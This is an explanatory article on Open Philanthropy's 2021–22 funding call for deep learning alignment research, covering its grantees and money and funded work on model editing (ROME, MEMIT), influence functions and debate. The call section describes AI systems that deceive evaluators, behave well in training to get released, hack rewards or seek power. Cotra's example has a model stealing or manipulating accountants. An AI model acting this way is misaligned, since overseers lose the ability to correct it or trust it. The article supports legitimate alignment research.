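# Grantees and funded projects of Open Philanthropy's 2021–22 call for deep learning alignment research

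## The call, the list of grantees and the money

In October 2021 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for funding for AI alignment projects that used deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies most modern AI. It chose among the proposals that winter and recorded the grants in its public database as a single entry, dated April 2022. The newest version of that entry, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, is on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for Open Philanthropy's grants. It lists 24 researchers at 21 institutions and a total of $16,604,737. Most of the projects concerned language models, the neural networks that are trained to predict text and that chatbots run on.

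Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommends grants, and its main funder, Good Ventures, pays for them. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up Good Ventures. It has no full-time staff and distributes its money on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, according to the OECD's profile of it as an aid donor, *Good Ventures Foundation*. Tracing the grants therefore requires comparing two sets of records. Open Philanthropy's database lists the researchers but gives only one sum for all of them. Good Ventures' tax returns list sums by institution, without the researchers' names.

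### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (the call) describes alignment as the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers and still "robustly try to do what their designers intended". Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the part of the call that explains why this might be hard. They thought it plausible that AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people later this century. They worried that such systems could acquire objectives nobody wanted, and could gain and keep power in pursuing them until humans had lost most or all of their influence over the future. They also argued that there may be commercial and military reasons to deploy a system whose objectives are in doubt if it is cheaper or quicker to build than one whose objectives its makers can be sure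 of. Research that makes trustworthy systems easier to build is therefore valuable too.

One way to give a large neural network good objectives is to have people judge its behaviour and turn their judgments into a reward signal, a score that the network is trained to raise. Beckstead and Bergal described four ways this could fail. The simplest is inadequate human feedback, where people cannot tell what deserves a reward because the behaviour is so complex or its consequences take so long to work out. A system that had learned undesirable objectives and knew a lot about people and its own training could also deceive its evaluators by acting in ways that look good on the surface but turn out badly.

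Misgeneralisation occurs when a system behaves badly in situations unlike those it met in training. In competent misgeneralisation, the system received plentiful, good feedback and behaved well throughout training, but in some new setting it keeps its abilities and pursues an objective nobody wanted. In deceptive misgeneralisation, the system behaves well in training on purpose, because this makes its designers more likely to release it, and once released it can pursue its real aims more effectively. A draft of the same *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* treated the two forms of deception as sub-cases, one of inadequate feedback and the other of competent misgeneralisation, while the published call puts all four failures on the same level. Both texts single out deception because the system and its designers are then adversaries.

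Proposals had to fit one of four research directions:

- Measuring and forecasting risks: measuring concrete dangers, such as reward hacking (scoring well on the reward by doing something nobody intended), misgeneralisation and unexpected new abilities, and following them as systems improve.
- Techniques for enhancing human feedback: finding general ways to produce good reward signals for tasks where this would otherwise be too difficult, expensive or slow.
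- Interpretability: working out the mechanisms inside neural networks, for instance by matching small structures in a network to algorithms that people can understand.
- Truthful and honest AI: developing systems that avoid saying false things (truthful) and accurately report what they believe (honest), while still doing well on standard benchmarks.

The four directions do not correspond one to one with the four failures. Feedback techniques address inadequate feedback directly. Interpretability was meant to expose failures that nobody had anticipated, including objectives that would surface only outside training. Part of the case for honesty was that it would also improve feedback, since a system that accurately reports the consequences of its own actions is easier to evaluate. Open Philanthropy wanted measurements of risk chiefly to direct later research and to strengthen the arguments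 for taking certain risks seriously. None of the directions is specifically about deception, though interpretability and honesty both bear on it.

Anyone could apply, whether from a university, a company or independently. Grants were limited to $1 million in total for up to two years, and applicants who wanted more had to explain why their work would not fit within the limit. The draft set the limit at $750,000 and capped university overheads at 10% of a project's direct costs, so a full grant would have left at least about $680,000 for salaries, computing and data. The draft form encouraged applicants to budget for more computing than academic grants usually allow. In the published call, Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. The publicly available language models it could suggest at the time were GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B.

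Applicants submitted a CV, a budget, an estimate of the project's length, and a description of two to five pages. The description had to cover the planned steps, the hoped-for result, and how that result would help to avoid the failures above or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI takes control from humanity. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend most of their pages on the steps and the hoped-for result, but said it would examine the argument about impact critically. So a researcher with no background in alignment could apply with an ordinary machine learning project, as long as the link to alignment was convincing.

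Open Philanthropy posted the call on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, with a deadline of January 10, 2022, which it later extended by one week. Review had two stages. Open Philanthropy planned to tell applicants by late February whether they had passed the first. It might then send questions or ask for an interview, and it expected to decide by late March.

Grantees had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. The call did not require them to publish these reports, which is one reason the public record of the grants consists mostly of papers. Each grant covered one project and could not be renewed, but Open Philanthropy said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants.

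### Who is on the list

The May 2025 version of the database entry has the following names. Open Philanthropy misspells one of them, Tatsunori Hashimoto's, in every version.

| Research direction | Number | Grantees and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern); Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia); Yonatan Belinkov (Technion); Ruth Fong (Princeton); Surya Ganguli (Stanford); Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
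| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago); Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 | Yoav Artzi (Cornell); Samuel Bowman (New York University); Greg Durrett (Texas at Austin); Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech); Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts at Amherst); Daniel Kang (Illinois); Victor Veitch (University of Chicago) |
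| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | David Blei (Columbia); Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI); Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Massachusetts Institute of Technology); Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford); He He (New York University); Dan Klein (Berkeley); David Krueger (Cambridge); Colin Raffel (North Carolina at Chapel Hill) |
| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

Of the 21 institutions, 17 are in the United States, two in Canada, one in Israel and one in the United Kingdom. Stanford has three grantees, New York University has two, and the others have one each. Although the call was open to industry and independent researchers, every grantee on the current list worked at a university or degree-granting institute except the one at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle.

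The first list was less academic. In late 2022, Open Philanthropy's page of the same title gave a total of $14,459,002 and also listed 24 grantees, but four had no institution beside their names: Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang under interpretability, Gabriel Recchia under human feedback, and James Payor under "Other". By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had raised the total to $15,700,072 and the list had 23 names. The four independent recipients were gone, and Ganguli, Kang and Krueger had been added. The May 2025 version added only Belinkov. Twenty people appear in all three versions, and 28 appear in at least one.

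Open Philanthropy does not explain the four removals. The people removed were the only ones listed without an institution, so it may have stopped naming private individuals. In 2022 the list came "with institution name in parentheses if applicable", and the March 2024 version dropped the words "if applicable", which fits this explanation. But the evidence is weak, because the words are back in the May 2025 version, where every name has an institution. Some of the grants may instead have fallen through, or Open Philanthropy may have moved them elsewhere in its records. The total can't show which explanation is right, because three new names were added between the same two versions in which the four disappeared, and the total rose by $1,241,070.

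### What single grants were worth

The entry does not list amounts for individual grantees. Dividing the latest total by the number of people on the latest list gives a mean of about $692,000, below the $1 million limit. This is a rough estimate because Open Philanthropy writes that recipients "include" the people it lists, so there may be others, and the total may still include money for the four people whose names it removed. Counting those four, the mean across all 28 grantees is about $593,000.

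Good Ventures' tax returns allow a partial check. Grants that Open Philanthropy recorded in April 2022 could have been paid before or after the foundation's tax year ended on June 30. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists every payment with its recipient and a brief purpose. For the year before, Intellispect, which compiles data from nonprofits' filings, shows one payment that appears to belong to the call. Each of the five payments below went to an institution on the list, for a purpose that fits a particular grantee's work or the direction under which Open Philanthropy placed that person.

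| Recipient | Purpose, shortened | Amount | Likely grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia University | Adversarial attacks on interpretability methods | $102,000 | Eugene Belilovsky |
| Technion | Interpretability of large language models | $260,499 | Yonatan Belinkov |
| "AI Squared" | A belief and reasoning dataset that tests consistency | $500,000 | Peter Clark |
| Stanford University | Honesty in language models | $700,000 | Tatsunori Hashimoto |
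| New York University | Testing the truthfulness of AI systems | $965,795 | He He |

The names in the last column are inferences. The Concordia match is the safest, because the university has one grantee and the payment's stated purpose is narrow. Stanford and New York University each have more than one grantee but only one under truthful and honest AI, so those matches depend on the research direction. "AI Squared" is probably AI2, the Allen Institute's usual abbreviation, since it would be a strange coincidence if a different organisation had received half a million dollars for a dataset on the consistency of beliefs. Good Ventures recorded no further instalments due for the four payments in the later return, so they are probably whole grants unless some money was paid before July 2022.

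Two more sums probably came from this call, but the match is less certain. Northeastern University received $355,870 for an initiative on the "interpretable control" of AI, with another $244,130 approved for later, for a total of $600,000. Bau is the university's only grantee and works on interpretability. The return also lists two Northeastern entries of $281,064 each, one paid and one still to come, but these add up to a separate Open Philanthropy grant for Bau's research from November 2022. New York University received $1,000,000, the most the call allowed, for "language model alignment research". Open Philanthropy used nearly the same words for a separate $40,000 grant, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for a project led by Bowman. This suggests that the $1,000,000 was also for Bowman's work, but does not prove that it came from this call.

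The other payment descriptions are too general to match to particular grants. Good Ventures paid the University of Toronto for "projects related to AI alignment", which could well be Grosse's grant but would describe almost anything in the field. It also made two payments to Cornell for AI research, and their descriptions don't show which, if either, was Artzi's. Other universities on the list, including Michigan, Texas and Georgia Tech, do not appear in the later return. Good Ventures may have paid them before July 2022. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's filings, lists charitable disbursements of $343.6 million in the year to June 2022, slightly more than in the following year and easily enough to include the missing grants.

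The five sums in the table add up to about $2.5 million, or 15% of the call's total. Including the two less certain sums brings this to $4.1 million, about a quarter. The largest of the seven grants is almost ten times the smallest, so the mean is a poor guide to what any one researcher received.

The Technion payment also shows that the entry is an imprecise record of events. Good Ventures had paid it by June 2023, yet Belinkov's name was still missing from the list in March 2024. When his name appeared, the total had risen by $904,665, more than three times the sum in the tax return. Most of that increase must have come from something else, perhaps extra money for people already on the list or a later grant to Belinkov. The entry's April 2022 date is therefore best read as the date of the programme, not the start date of each grant.

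This was a large sum by the standards of Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2022, but it was divided among many people. Even the first total of $14.5 million was more than the $13.3 million that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received that March for research on trends in AI and their effects, or the $10.7 million that Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, received in August. Each of those grants supported a single organisation, and Redwood's was about fifteen times the mean grant under the call. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported recommendations of more than $650 million for 2022, of which the call made up about 2%. He included the deep learning projects in a short list of the year's highlights in AI, next to Redwood. Open Philanthropy found most of its grants through its own searches and contacts,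 and had only recently begun to use open calls on this scale.

### How far a paper can be credited to a grant

The progress reports are not public, so the main evidence of what the grants funded is the acknowledgements section of papers, where researchers thank their funders. An acknowledgement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for some of the work, but it seldom shows which grant the money came from. By the end of 2022, Bau had support from Open Philanthropy under two separate grants, and Bowman had the small grant through Berkeley as well as the one from the call. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 also lists dozens of scholarships for individuals, many from an AI fellowship programme, so a paper by a grantee's group may thank Open Philanthropy because one of its doctoral students held such a fellowship.

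Publication dates help a little in identifying papers funded through the call. A project of up to two years that began in the spring or summer of 2022 would produce most of its papers between late 2022 and 2025, allowing for slow starts and slow publication. A paper from those years that fits the grantee's research direction and acknowledges Open Philanthropy was probably funded at least partly through the call, and one that names the grant or the programme certainly was. A missing acknowledgement is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement, because authors sometimes forget funders or leave them out.

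An acknowledgement of funding cannot show whether the work would have happened without it. Most grantees had university posts, which gave them students and the chance to apply for other funding. Some would have run much the same experiments without Open Philanthropy, perhaps later or with smaller models, and others may have changed subject because of the call. Telling these cases apart would require the original proposals or the researchers' own accounts of what they would have done instead.

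## Grants for interpretability

In the call, Open Philanthropy used "interpretability" to mean mechanistic interpretability, or reverse-engineering trained networks. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, wrote the full description of this direction, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. Olah compared a network's parameters to the low-level instructions of a complex computer program. Programmers can read code to catch problems that nobody thought to test for, and Olah hoped that auditors would one day be able to read networks the same way.

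Olah listed six conditions for projects. They should map parameters to understandable algorithms, and aim to explain a small part of a network rigorously rather than the whole loosely. Their methods should work on standard, widely used networks and be able to reveal algorithms that nobody expected. Projects should also offer a plausible path to understanding a network completely, without the work becoming unmanageable as models grow. Size was the main difficulty. The largest circuit (a group of connected neurons that performs one computation) that anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, while language models had billions.

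Open Philanthropy was especially interested in proposals to scale up these methods. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with almost all of Olah's description but thought people should mostly not worry about scale yet, because they almost never understood even a small piece of a network well.

### Bau and Belinkov's project

The best-documented interpretability grant went to David Bau at Northeastern and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion for "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". According to Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, their groups would build tools for mapping, evaluating and controlling how large language models process knowledge. Belinkov thought the research would help address unexpected and possibly harmful behaviour in these models.

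The title closely matches the stated purpose of the $600,000 that Good Ventures approved for Northeastern, which makes it much more likely that this money came from the call. With the Technion's $260,499, the project would have received about $860,000, within the limit for a single proposal. A shared project might also explain why Belinkov was missing from the early lists, if Open Philanthropy at first listed only Bau.

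One of the questions that Olah thought most relevant to safety was how large language models store factual knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues had begun to answer it before the award, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The first version came out in February 2022, while Open Philanthropy was still reviewing applications, and its acknowledgements mention the American defence research agency DARPA and Israeli funders but not Open Philanthropy. The final version adds that the Open Philanthropy grant supported Kevin Meng, Bau and Belinkov. So the grant helped to finish and extend research whose main idea predated it.

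### How causal tracing locates a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

Causal tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact by corrupting the input and then restoring the model's internal state piece by piece. The probabilities below come from an example of the method in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

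1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save every hidden state. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but put back the saved hidden state of one token at one layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more of the fact that state carries. Repeat this for every token and layer.

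Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once. Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model, and found two places where restoring a state had a strong effect. They had expected the one just before the model's answer, but not the earlier one at the last token of the subject's name.

To find out which part of the network was responsible, they repeated the experiment with the MLPs at that token frozen in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers now had much less effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers look up the fact by taking in a representation of the subject and adding what the model has learned about it. Attention then carries this information to the end of the sentence.

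### How an edit rewrites it

If an MLP works like a lookup table, changing one entry should change one fact. Meng and colleagues based Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this idea. ROME treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value v, which represents what the model recalls about it. Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome takes three steps.

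1. Find the key. Run the model on several short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the input to W at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change the model's general idea of what the Eiffel Tower is.
3. Change the weights. Replace W with W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The matrix C summarises the keys already in use, estimated from Wikipedia text.

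Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the new fact is stored. Of all the matrices with this property, W′ has the smallest squared error on the associations already in the memory. After such an edit, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, described a train journey from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower that ended in Rome, which shows that it had done more than memorise one sentence.

For systematic tests, the team assembled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. In the February version's tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. For prompts about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 74.1% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) scored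 about as well on the first two measures but only 40.4% on the third. When the researchers changed late attention weights instead of the MLP, the model could repeat the new statement but almost always failed on rewordings.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest product of the grant. It presents MEMIT, a method that inserts thousands of facts at once, whereas ROME changes one fact in one layer. Meng and colleagues released the paper in October 2022, six months after the award, and thanked Open Philanthropy for an "AI Alignment grant" that supported the project.

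For each fact, MEMIT first calculates the hidden state that would produce the new answer. It then spreads the necessary change over several MLP layers (six in GPT-J), working upwards and recalculating after each one. ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new ones. The change to each layer is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where K₁ contains the new keys, R is the old weights' error on the new facts, and C₀ represents the old keys. A larger C₀ protects existing knowledge but makes new facts harder to insert.

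Meng and colleagues obtained these results after inserting 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Same, with reworded prompts | Right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Fine-tuning also destroyed the model's ability to write fluent text. ROME had started to deteriorate by 32 edits. MEMIT did almost as well on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, but it still lowered GPT-J's score on similar subjects by about ten percentage points. MEMIT's edits also work in only one direction, so teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple does not teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook.

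The project did well on two of Olah's conditions, working at scale and using standard models. It did less well on a third, discovering the unexpected, because the researcher has to choose a fact in advance and express it as a subject, a relation and an object. An auditor could use causal tracing to study a suspected problem but would struggle to find problems they weren't already looking for.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

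Hase and colleagues challenged the link between locating facts and editing them. If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at several layers, and found almost no relationship between the tracing result and the success of the edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer they tried except the last, even though tracing placed many facts at layers other than the one edited.

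They then tried variants of editing closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest variant, they trained the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where information is as the model processes a prompt, whereas editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong change in one layer may override what the others contribute. They left this explanation for later research to test.

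The objection is convincing but limited. A successful edit at layer 6 is not evidence that the model stored the fact there, but ROME and MEMIT still work, and Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped to reveal what the MLPs do at the end of a subject's name. They had discussed their methods and conclusions with Meng and Bau, whose February version had already suggested that any of the middle layers could store any fact. ROME's success well outside the middle layers is harder to reconcile with that view. The experiments covered only short English prompts and two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters. The result is still awkward for a project about "interpretable control", because the explanation did not show where to intervene.

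*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT by applying edits to the same model one after another. As the edits accumulated, both methods disturbed more unrelated facts and made the model forget earlier edits, although ROME lost almost three times as many of them as MEMIT. MEMIT's good results with 10,000 simultaneous edits therefore don't mean that it could keep a model up to date through daily corrections.

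Researchers have continued to use ROME. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended it to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studied how to detect edits. A rank-one change has such a simple form that it can reveal which layer someone altered. Detecting edits could help against the malicious ones Meng and colleagues had warned about. In *CounterMoral* (2026), researchers used ROME to edit moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They used an editing library's default layer and skipped causal tracing, which is reasonable if Hase and colleagues are right.

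### Later grants to Bau

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy made a separate grant of $562,128 over two years for Bau's research. In September 2023 it funded a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks in Bau's laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists this grant as $116,072, while copies elsewhere give $72,062, possibly an earlier figure. The entry describes the position only as research on mechanistic interpretability and lists no results. In 2024 Open Philanthropy granted another $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's research on language models.

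These three grants total about $1.77 million, almost three times Northeastern's $600,000. The last was larger than Northeastern's first grant, consistent with the call's statement that outstanding work might receive more funding, but it did not exceed the usual two years.

Bau also received a much larger sum from the US National Science Foundation, which gave $9 million for a computing service he leads that lets researchers remotely inspect and change the internal calculations of large models. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* lists the ROME and MEMIT papers among six related publications. The service addresses Olah's concern about scale, since few academic groups can afford to run the largest open models. The earlier papers may have helped Bau win the money, but Open Philanthropy does not appear in Northeastern's account.

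### Grosse's group and influence functions

Roger Grosse's group at Toronto studied which training examples a model's behaviour comes from. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. In the classical version, giving an example z a little more weight moves the model's parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss (its error) on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Combining this shift with the gradient of an output gives the predicted change in that output.

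The calculation assumes that training has reached a single best solution. Training of large networks usually stops before that, and these networks have many equally good solutions, so H may have no inverse. Researchers commonly replaced H with a simpler matrix that always has an inverse, but the results often disagreed with what happened when they retrained a network without the example.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Grosse's group showed that the adjusted calculation estimates how the network's parameters would move if the example's weight changed while penalties kept both the parameters and the predictions on other training data close to their current values. They called this the proximal Bregman response function. An influence score can therefore estimate this response accurately and still be a poor guide to the effect of full retraining.

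Grosse and colleagues applied this version to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Another approach follows an example's effect through all of training, which does not require the model to have reached a solution but takes far more computing. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, an approximation that takes less computing. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each, as explained in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

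The 2022 reformulation is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents it as a classical answer to the original method's poor performance, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) builds on it to choose data for steering a model's internal activations. None of this work extracts an algorithm from a network's parameters, so it fits Olah's first condition poorly, but it could still help an auditor trace an unexpected behaviour to its source. The papers' dates and subject are consistent with Grosse's grant, but their acknowledgements remain unchecked, so they may or may not be linked to the call.

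### The other interpretability grantees

Eugene Belilovsky's likely project uses adversarial attacks to test whether someone can manipulate an explanation of a network's behaviour. The results could help auditors judge whether to trust tools that produce such explanations, but the attacks would not by themselves reverse-engineer a network.

Open Philanthropy's entry lists no project titles for Ruth Fong or Surya Ganguli. Fong's grant may have funded a paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues on concept-based explanations, which describe a network's decisions in terms of familiar concepts, but the paper's funding also remains unchecked. The British government's AI Security Institute separately supports Ganguli's work with Eva Silverstein at Stanford on making AI training more predictable, but this does not show what he did under Open Philanthropy's call.

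The two independent researchers are harder to trace because Open Philanthropy listed them without an institution or a project and misspelled Monte MacDiarmid's surname as "MacDiarmind". MacDiarmid's grant may have funded a study of a maze-solving network, and Kevin Wang's may have funded the paper *Interpretability in the Wild*. Neither link has been confirmed, and Wang's name is so common that a name match alone would be weak evidence.

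## Grants for human feedback and for measuring risks

Open Philanthropy's human feedback direction addresses the problem that people can only reward behaviour they are able to judge. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Ajeya Cotra gave the example of a model trained to maximise profit, which might find that the easiest way to do so is to steal, or to manipulate whoever keeps the accounts. Evaluators who rated each action would discourage obvious theft, but they might approve theft carried out through a web of financial contracts too complex for them to follow. If they marked down everything they didn't understand, their models would be less useful and might lose out to models trained to maximise profit.

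Cotra wanted projects that would let people give adequate feedback on subjects the model knows better than they do, for example when rating translations from a language they can't read. She suggested using helper models to point out flaws in another model's statements and splitting a hard evaluation into smaller questions. She also proposed training a model on the judgments people reach after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then testing whether it satisfies people who have thought for five hours. She was especially interested in having non-experts evaluate work in fields such as law, medicine and programming.

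### Early tests of debate

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University studied debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do decides which is right. Training rewards the winner. If lying is harder than exposing a lie, the systems should learn to tell the truth, because an opponent will attack any claim it can refute.

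The group tested this with people in place of the AI systems. It used QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right or wrong answer and pick supporting excerpts. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. The crowdworkers did best when they saw the excerpts without the arguments. The opposing arguments did not respond to each other, so the researchers suggested that debate might need more than one turn.

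Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. This time the judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could always consult the story and the excerpts, but they saw the arguments for only some questions. After the second round, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% with them. When the researchers made it more rewarding to abstain if unsure, the figures fell to 66.7% and 64.7%. The arguments made no statistically significant difference. Poor writing in the arguments is unlikely to explain this result, since raters who had read the stories gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average.

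Neither study can be credited to the call. The single-turn paper came out in the month of the award, and its acknowledgements list other funders. The two-turn paper has no acknowledgements.

### A longer debate with a hidden story

The group's next debate paper, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), does acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support of Bowman, and it reports a benefit from debate. The team ran pilots in autumn 2022 and collected its data between February and August 2023, which fits a grant awarded that spring or summer.

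1. The judge reads a question with one right and one wrong answer, and gives a probability for each.
2. Two debaters who have read the story write opening statements at the same time. Each has 750 characters, up to 250 of which can be verified quotations. The judge never sees the full story.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, updates the probabilities, and either stops or accepts a small penalty for another round.
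4. At the end, the judge scores log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability of the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their side.

With this formula, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. The penalty stops them from continuing the debate for so long that the debaters quote most of the story.

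For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model may mislead an evaluator with nobody there to object. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as debater and adviser, but all the judges were human.

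| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who gave each answer a 50% chance and stopped immediately would score −1, which beats the average in every setting except human debate. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong judgments in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

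The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers also did not randomly assign sessions to the settings. They introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed in the meantime.

Michael and colleagues also argued that debate becomes more reliable as the debaters improve, while consultancy becomes less so. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The evidence is weak, however, because the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either human setting. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right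 answer.

### Why the results differed

In the two-turn study, judges could look through the story themselves, so they needed the arguments less. Michael and colleagues' judges depended on the debaters, who revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. These judges could also ask questions. A debater who lied to them always risked another round in which the opponent could expose the lie, whereas the two-turn debates ended after one reply.

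The two studies also compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who had the story and excerpts but no arguments. Michael and colleagues compared two ways of hearing arguments. Their result shows that an unreliable adviser is safer to consult when there is an opponent, but they did not test whether judges would do as well with the quotations alone. The findings are compatible if debate adds little when judges can check the source but helps when they can't. The second situation is closer to the one that worried Cotra.

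Even so, knowing a hidden story is a simple kind of expertise. In earlier debates about physics problems, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, and the honest debater could not say which step had failed. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem, but a short story offers few chances for such arguments. Their dishonest debaters may also have missed strategies that a very capable AI system would find.

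Later research has tested debate between AI systems more successfully. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the text from the judges but used language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from a baseline of 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models from 48% to 76%. These gains look much larger than Michael and colleagues' ten points, but the baselines were close to guessing, whereas Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which gave judges an adviser and quotations. Still, the finding that debate between models made no difference now seems specific to GPT-4 in 2023 rather than true of AI debaters in general.

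Bowman's separate $40,000 grant probably did not pay for the debate paper. The grant was for a dataset and methods for alignment research, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*. Bowman's slides for *alignment workshop 2023* list Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as separate funders of his group's work, but the debate paper names only Open Philanthropy.

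### Reward models that prefer long answers

Greg Durrett's group at the University of Texas at Austin studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, can copy even good human judgments badly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges "a grant from Open Philanthropy" along with support from the US National Science Foundation, Salesforce and Amazon. Durrett is the only grantee among the four authors and the paper fits his research direction, so the call probably paid for part of it.

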